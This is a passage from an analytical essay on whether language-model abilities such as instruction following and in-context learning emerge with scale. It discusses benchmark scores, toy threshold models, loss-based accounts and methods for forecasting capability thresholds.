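Newer tests check whether a model's answers meet explicit requirements, whereas FLAN's tested whether a model could do an unseen type of task. IFEval, the most common one, uses requirements that a program can verify, such as a length limit, a format or a word that the answer must include. IFBench works the same way but uses less familiar requirements.

Alibaba's Qwen team publishes scores for its small Qwen3.5 models, available by March 2026, and for larger open models. All the models below write out their reasoning before they answer.

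| Model | Total parameters | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B | 44.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B | 78.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B | 89.8 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 91.5 | 64.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS | 20B | 88.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 | 30B | 88.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 80B | 88.9 | 61.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS | 120B | 88.9 | 69.0 |

On IFEval, a 4-billion-parameter model matches models up to 30 times as large. This comparison makes the small models look somewhat better than they are, because each of the four larger models uses only a few billion parameters per token. On MultiChallenge, which tests instruction following over longer conversations, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.0 and the 120-billion-parameter model 45.3. Within the Qwen3.5 family, IFBench scores rise with each increase in size up to 9 billion parameters, so added size still helps with less familiar requirements after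 IFEval scores have levelled off.

IFEval scores near 90 percent may partly reflect practice on the kinds of requirements IFEval tests. *STAIF* (2026) reports that further training on instructions brought an 8-billion-parameter model about level with Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 on IFEval. Gemini satisfied every requirement in 89.8 percent of IFEval prompts but in only 39.7 percent of prompts from IFBench, which tests less familiar requirements. GPT-4.1 fell from 87.8 to 38.7 percent. Large models therefore also have trouble with unfamiliar requirements.

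Most of the jump in score at the apparent threshold between 0.8 and 2 billion parameters comes from the written reasoning. When Qwen tested the models without it, they scored 52.1 and 61.2 on IFEval, a difference of 9 points instead of 35. Writing out reasoning before answering raised the 2-billion model's score by 17 points and lowered the 0.8-billion model's by 8. Because it helps only the larger model, written reasoning is an emergent technique in this pair by the 2022 definition. Following instructions is not emergent here, because the smallest model already satisfies many of them, although its score of 52 overstates its ability a little, since an answer can meet some requirements by accident.

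Models of similar size can also differ widely. On IFBench, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters scored 26.7, while the newer Qwen3.5 with 2 billion scored 41.3. In independent tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), the 2-billion Qwen3.5 matched a 7-billion model from another family on a general index of ability. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) gives a possible reason for such differences in instruction following. It found that selecting better training examples improved models on tests of knowledge and answer quality but not on IFEval, which suggests that following instructions depends more on how many kinds of instruction the data cover.

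Size matters more in languages with less training text. *IndicIFEval* (2026) tested models in 14 Indian languages and found that they followed even simple instructions less well than in English, though Hindi came close. The models mostly kept to a requested format but struggled to include exact words and to work across two languages. Larger models and written reasoning both narrowed the gap with English. If there is a minimum size for following instructions, it depends on the instruction and the language, and in these tests it was below a billion parameters for simple requirements in English.

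### One capacity or two

If instruction following and learning from examples are the same capacity, evidence about how one depends on size also applies to the other. Bigoulaeva and colleagues provide the closest test. They found, as described earlier, that a base model's results with examples correlate with its instruction-tuned version's results without them. Their design compared five arrangements of each base model:

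| Model | What the prompt contained |
|---|---|
| Base | The question only |
| Base | The question and real examples |
| Instruction-tuned | The question only |
| Tuned to write examples before answering | The question only |
| Base | The question and the examples written by the model above |

The researchers used 37 of the datasets in the FLAN collection for the tuning. They ranked the tasks by score, once for the tuned model and once for the prompted model, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A direct comparison of scores would usually have favoured the tuned model, because it had trained on far more material than fits in a prompt. They repeated the tuning three times for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to check that the result didn't depend on a single run. The correlation held in all the models they tested.

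Some of the tuned models' success comes from practice on the same or similar tasks. Relative to chance, the 13-billion-parameter model did best on four tasks it was trained on, less well on three related tasks, and worst on six tasks of other kinds. A more careful experiment that varied the tuning tasks had a result in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant. The base and tuned models were most alike on the unfamiliar tasks. That fits the idea that they share a capacity, but two models also have less room to differ when scores are low.

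The correlation doesn't show that the two are one capacity, since instructions and examples could be separate ways of drawing on the same skill. The experiment also can't show whether a shared capacity would emerge with scale, because Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested no model below 7 billion parameters, and both methods already work at that size.

Other experiments suggest that the two capacities only partly overlap. Longpre and colleagues found that putting examples in as little as 5 percent of the training prompts greatly improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance on prompts without examples. When they removed all prompts with examples from the training, the model's MMLU score fell by 3 points when it was tested without examples and by nearly 14 points when it was tested with them. Training on either kind of prompt therefore helps with the other, but not equally. Examples also improved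 the instruction-tuned 137-billion-parameter FLAN model's performance on every type of task, most of all when the answer was long or had a complicated form.

Instruction following and in-context learning also appear at different model sizes. Flan-T5-large can do tasks from instructions alone, though Lu and colleagues consider it too small to learn from examples. Instruction tuning made FLAN's 8-billion-parameter base model worse, yet smaller GPT-3 models already did better on average when given examples. If both abilities depended on one capacity with a single size threshold, we would expect them to appear at the same size.

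### Models trained to reason

Many current models, including Qwen3.5, have also been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs instead of only showing the model good ones. These models can solve hard problems from a plain request. On a test of mathematics questions with pictures, Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model scored 74.6 percent with a fixed prompt that told it to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

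Such results weaken the claim that small models need worked examples in the prompt, but they don't settle whether the model is using the implicit ICL that Lu and colleagues proposed. Bigoulaeva and colleagues mention OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, only as one that still fails on some reasoning and planning tasks, and their own models were not trained with reinforcement learning. So their finding that tuning adds no new abilities may not extend to reinforcement learning. Researchers could test this by giving the base version of a reasoning model solved examples and checking whether it can solve the same problems as the trained version.

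### In what sense instructions require scale

In the FLAN series, instruction tuning met both conditions for emergence, which most of the evidence on ICL doesn't show. Instruction tuning failed in small models and worked in large ones, and extrapolating from the harm it did at 8 billion parameters would have given the wrong prediction for 68 billion. The strong form of premise 2 correctly describes those five models.

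But the objection depends on a claim about language models in general. Within about a year, different training had lowered the size at which tuning helped from 68 billion parameters to 80 million. A threshold that training can lower this far can't be the size that instruction following requires. "Models need scale to use instructions" is true only in the weak sense that, with comparable training, larger models usually follow more kinds of instruction, and more reliably.

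## What would follow if in-context learning does emerge with scale

If in-context learning (ICL) does emerge with scale, as the relocation objection holds, the reduction claim would still explain something, because one capacity would account for many abilities. But predicting ICL would not be enough to predict those abilities, though both sides tend to assume it would. A capacity can grow smoothly while models abruptly start to succeed at separate tasks that depend on it, so a forecaster also has to know how much of it each task requires.

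### Explaining an ability and explaining it away

Suppose a patient's thermometer reads 40 degrees. An infection would explain the fever, which would still be real. If someone had left the thermometer on a radiator, that would explain the fever away, because the patient never had one.

If a strict scoring rule created the apparent jump in performance, nothing in the model changed abruptly. By contrast, if GPT-3 solves bookshelf puzzles through ICL, as the reduction claim holds, it still solves them and smaller models still fail. That claim explains away only the idea that a separate reasoning ability produces these successes. Lu and colleagues' phrase "not truly emergent" suggests more than that, and the relocation objection is a fair reply to it.

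An explanation can be useful even if it leaves its starting point unexplained. Newton's law of gravity accounted for falling stones, tides and the orbits of planets, although Newton couldn't say what caused gravity. Friedman (1974) argued in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that we understand the world better when we have fewer independent assumptions to accept. By that standard, replacing fourteen unexplained jumps with one is progress, even if the remaining jump is just as sudden.

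Friedman's theory needs a way to decide which assumptions are independent. Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification*, note that the philosopher Philip Kitcher criticised the theory without analysing independence. Independent assumptions are tricky to count here too, because ICL alone doesn't explain why three-digit addition works in a smaller GPT-3 model than five-digit addition does. Each task still has its own threshold, so explaining the fourteen jumps by ICL still leaves one capacity and fourteen thresholds unexplained.

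Explaining the other abilities through in-context learning is still better than listing them as separate jumps, because the explanation is easier to test. If all the tasks depend on in-context learning, impairing it should lower performance on all of them, and they should become solvable in roughly the same order in every model family. A shared order would be weak evidence by itself, since easier tasks tend to become solvable first whatever the cause.

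### One cause and many thresholds

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a smooth cause can have abrupt effects. Let ICL strength *s* rise by 1 for each tenfold increase in parameters, so that it is 9 at 1 billion parameters and 10 at 10 billion. Each task *i* has a threshold *tᵢ*, the strength at which a model succeeds half the time. The probability of success is

*P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − tᵢ) / 0.15))*

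For three tasks with different thresholds, the formula gives:

| Parameters | ICL strength | Task A, *t* = 9.3 | Task B, *t* = 10.5 | Task C, *t* = 11.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9 | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 billion | 10 | 99% | 3% | 0% |
| 100 billion | 11 | 100% | 97% | 6% |
| 1 trillion | 12 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

ICL strength rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but on every task the success rate jumps at one row. A 4.6-fold increase in parameters is enough to raise it from 10 to 90 percent, and consecutive models in a series often differ in size by more than that.

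*Emergent abilities and grokking* (Barak, 2023) makes the same point with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Language models face many hurdles of different heights, and nobody has measured most of them.

This weakens Lu and colleagues' reply that ICL is predictable from smaller models. ICL is perfectly predictable in the table, but someone who had tested only the two smaller models would have seen both score 0 percent on task C, and couldn't have told whether success would come at 100 billion parameters, at a trillion or never. Smooth growth in ICL would refute the strong form of the objection, but it wouldn't provide the reassurance about future abilities that Lu and colleagues wanted.

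Researchers have misjudged a real threshold in this way. With one example in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on WiC, the word-meaning test. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues recount that a larger model of the same general design, PaLM, was enough, with performance jumping between 62 and 540 billion parameters.

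In principle, a forecaster could find the thresholds in the simple model by testing small models very precisely. The formula can be rearranged as

*ln(P / (1 − P)) = (s − tᵢ) / 0.15*

The left side, called the log-odds, rises in a straight line with ICL strength. On task B, a model with 1 billion parameters succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts, and one with 2 billion about once in 3,000. A line through those two points reaches even odds at a strength of 10.5, the correct threshold. Berti and colleagues describe a method, PASSUNTIL, that detects such rare successes by sampling very many answers, though its inventors tested it only on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters.

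Guessing would hide these successes on a multiple-choice test. With four options, it would take more than 100 million questions to notice that a model knew one answer in 22,000. Performance on real tasks also may not follow a straight line over such a long range. In 2023, Jason Wei agreed in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that a smooth measure would matter if it predicted the abrupt one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any did.

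The strong form of the objection requires ICL itself to jump. If its strength leapt from 9 to 12 between two neighbouring model sizes, tasks A, B and C would all become solvable at the same size. Abilities that depend on ICL should then arrive together within a model family, but in Wei and colleagues' list of thresholds they arrive at different sizes. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters but four- and five-digit numbers only at 175 billion. DeepMind's Gopher models first beat chance at recognising toxic comments at 7.1 billion parameters, and on a test of truthful answers at 280 billion.

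Some tasks might have come later because they also required more knowledge, or the jump in ICL might have been only partial. Still, gradual growth in ICL explains a spread of thresholds more easily than one large jump does. So the more of these abilities the objector attributes to ICL in premise 1, the harder it is to believe the strong form of premise 2.

A task may not have one fixed threshold. Zhao and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on tasks such as counting, with different random starting points. Near the critical size, the models split into those that succeeded and those that failed, and the share that succeeded grew smoothly with size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that abilities also appear at random times during training, based on ten runs at each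 of five model sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters.

The 3 percent for task B in the table could therefore mean that every model with 10 billion parameters gets 3 percent of the questions right, or that three training runs in a hundred produce a model that reliably solves the task. In the second case, a company that trains a single large model can only estimate in advance how likely the model is to solve the task.

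### Emergence without a jump

If ICL grows smoothly, as the average few-shot gains in GPT-3 and the bit-string results in Qwen3 suggest, it isn't emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition. The relocation objection is stronger under other definitions of emergence that don't require a jump.

Wei and colleagues trace their definition to *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), an essay on how the sciences relate to each other. Anderson, a physicist, accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the world from them. For example, physicists had the laws they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it.

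One of Anderson's examples involves a gradual change with size. An ammonia molecule is shaped like a pyramid and inverts, or turns inside out, about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never inverts, so it keeps the left- or right-handed form in which a living thing made it. The larger molecule has a lasting property that the smaller ones lack, though no sudden change separates them.

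By this standard, ICL could be emergent even if it grows smoothly. Nobody deduced it from the training rule that adjusts a network's weights, and researchers needed new concepts such as induction heads to understand it. Other abilities could also be emergent even if the reduction claim is true, because Anderson thought a property could be emergent and still consist of simpler parts. But the standard may be too easy to meet. Hardly anyone can work out what a trained network will do from its training rule, so nearly everything it does might qualify.

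*Large Language Models and Emergence* sets a stricter test. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell require a compact description of what happens inside the system, one that predicts its behaviour without tracking every small part. Engineers can predict how water flows from bulk properties such as pressure, without following each molecule. The paper lists five signs of emergence and expects at least some of them to be present:

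1. Adding more components produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
2. A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces one.
3. The system compresses information and uses the compressed form.
4. It develops an internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
5. It can use what it learned from one task to solve different ones.

The paper requires more evidence of emergence for trained systems than for water, because training can put complicated behaviour into a network piece by piece. Good test scores and sudden improvement aren't enough to show emergence. A computer program may work only once its last control loop is in place, but the paper denies that this makes its success emergent. The formation of induction heads looks similar, since the circuit is almost useless until both layers work. An objector who uses this definition should therefore point to the circuit's simplicity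 rather than its sudden arrival.

The paper mentions ICL only briefly and doesn't judge whether it is emergent. But ICL may be the best candidate in this debate, because researchers know more about its mechanisms than about those of most other abilities. Berti and colleagues adopt a similar standard. They ask whether a simple circuit tracks the ability, whether changing the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit makes the individual weights irrelevant to predicting the behaviour.

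The evidence on the first two questions is good for the circuit that Yang and colleagues found for ABA and ABB sequences. It includes the interventions described earlier and a simple decoder that identified whether a word played role A or role B more than 98 percent of the time, even for words it hadn't been trained on. The same three stages also appeared in tasks with letter-string and verbal analogies. The answer to the third question is less satisfying, because neither the symbolic heads nor induction heads follow their simple descriptions exactly.

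If ICL is emergent in this sense, the objector can say that the reduction claim explains abilities by something that is truly emergent. But the mechanism may not need a large model, since two-layer networks form induction heads. The discovery would also be reassuring, because a compact description makes a system easier to predict and control. *Large Language Models and Emergence* gives this as one reason for caring about emergence.

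### A common cause

So far, the argument has assumed that ICL produces the other abilities. But ICL and those abilities might improve together because they all depend on how well a model has learned to predict text. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies grow together without either causing the other, because both increase with age.

The main evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with equal pretraining loss did about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size or amount of training data. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematics problems in both languages, scores stayed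 near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed.

Du and colleagues still found the threshold for exam questions when they measured the probability given to the correct answer, so strict scoring didn't create it. It is striking that all four tests share a threshold of 2.2, but it would be more so if the tests were independent. One mathematics test is a translation of the other, and the two exam tests are closely related.

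A sudden gain in ICL doesn't easily explain this threshold. Scores rose steadily on RACE, a reading test that, like the exams, used multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. If models with a loss above 2.2 couldn't use examples, they should have failed RACE too, unless they could answer its questions without them. Du and colleagues suggest that the exam questions are simply harder.

They also show how a threshold in loss becomes a threshold in model size. With a fixed amount of training data, the loss of a model with *N* parameters is approximately

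*L = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α*

where *L∞* is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, and *N₀* and *α* are constants. An ability that appears once the loss falls to *η* therefore requires

*N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)*

Suppose *N₀* is 1 billion, *α* is 0.5 and *L∞* is 1.7. An ability with a loss threshold of 2.2 then requires 4 billion parameters, and one with a threshold of 2.0 requires 11 billion. If more training data lowered *L∞* to 1.6, the first ability would require 2.8 billion. So smoothly falling loss can produce separate thresholds in model size, and those thresholds move when training improves.

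If this account is right, the reduction claim and the relocation objection both wrongly assume Premise 1, that ICL explains the other abilities. ICL would be one more ability that improves as loss falls, and the point at which it emerges would have no special importance for the others.

Loss predicts performance well across many models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between test scores and bits per character across 31 models and 12 benchmarks. Bits per character is a form of loss that allows comparison between models with different tokens. But loss is an average of prediction errors, so it summarises what a model has learned and doesn't itself cause anything. Berti and colleagues suspect that something else drives both loss and abilities. Loss also fails to predict performance in some cases, such as the Basque models,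 which had nearly equal loss but very different ICL.

An experiment could help separate the two accounts. Researchers could disable the heads that matter most for few-shot accuracy in an instruction-tuned model, check that its loss on ordinary text has barely changed, and test it without examples. Its accuracy should fall if the model relies on implicit ICL, but most of it should survive if ICL and the other abilities only share a cause.

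### Forecasting the thresholds

Whatever the underlying cause, the practical question is whether anyone can find a task's threshold before a model crosses it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to do this for few-shot prompts. They relied on the fact that further training on a task, called fine-tuning, lets weaker models succeed at it. Their method has three steps:

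1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in its training, when it still does no better than guessing with a few-shot prompt.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of data from the task. For each amount, estimate the pretraining loss at which fine-tuned models begin to succeed.
3. Extend the trend down to the handful of examples that fit in a few-shot prompt.

If *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, the loss at which success begins is approximately

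*E = k × (ln D)^α + C*

with *k*, *α* and *C* fitted separately for each task. For illustration, let *k* be 0.005, *α* be 2 and *C* be 2.0. With 5,000 examples, success begins at a loss of 2.36, and with 500 it begins at 2.19. Extending the curve to 5 examples gives 2.01, the predicted few-shot threshold.

Snell and colleagues made their forecasts with copies of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked them against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. For all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the real one. They then left out the more advanced copies to see how early they could make a successful forecast. For the MMLU exam questions, the first model to succeed took 4.3 times as much compute to train as the best model used in the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 for grade-school mathematics, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 for common-sense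 questions.

This is good evidence that some thresholds can be predicted. Snell and colleagues made these forecasts without measuring ICL strength, even though they were forecasting performance on prompts that contained examples. So a forecaster may not need to know whether ICL grows smoothly.

But the method can't predict far ahead. If models share the same training data, compute is proportional to size, so a 4.3-fold lead in compute is about 0.6 on the scale of ICL strength used earlier. A developer planning a model ten times as large would need a lead of 1 on that scale. By comparison, Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had forecast performance 1,000 times ahead in compute on tasks where models were already succeeding.

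An error of 0.1 nats can also matter a great deal. In a harder trial, Snell and colleagues used Llama 2 models to forecast success on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 percent of them. They predicted that success would begin once the loss fell by about another 0.15 nats, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, a small difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in model size. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check the forecast against.

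It is also unclear whether fine-tuning shifts the threshold by bringing out a skill the model already has or by speeding up the learning of a new one. If the skill is already there, few-shot prompts fail at first because the model can't yet use the examples to reach it. That would fit the version of the reduction claim in which ICL gives access to abilities rather than creating them.

Another way to forecast an ability is to watch for part of its mechanism. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and recorded when each formed a previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit. The models later acquired induction in almost the same order as they had formed these heads (a rank correlation of 0.977). The head typically formed 975 steps before induction appeared, or about 15 percent of the training run.

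The signal can also give false alarms. In an artificial language where the previous token was useful for another reason, the same head formed in all ten models that Howe had prevented from acquiring induction. A rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. These forecasts concern when an ability appears during one training run, not the model size it requires, and they work only when researchers already know the mechanism.

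Both methods also start from an ability someone has already identified, so neither can find the threshold for a task that nobody has thought to test. Snell and colleagues' method requires training data for the task, and they warn that fine-tuning may work less well for AI agents that have to combine many skills. Wei and colleagues point out that we probably don't know the full range of tasks that models can do with few-shot prompts.
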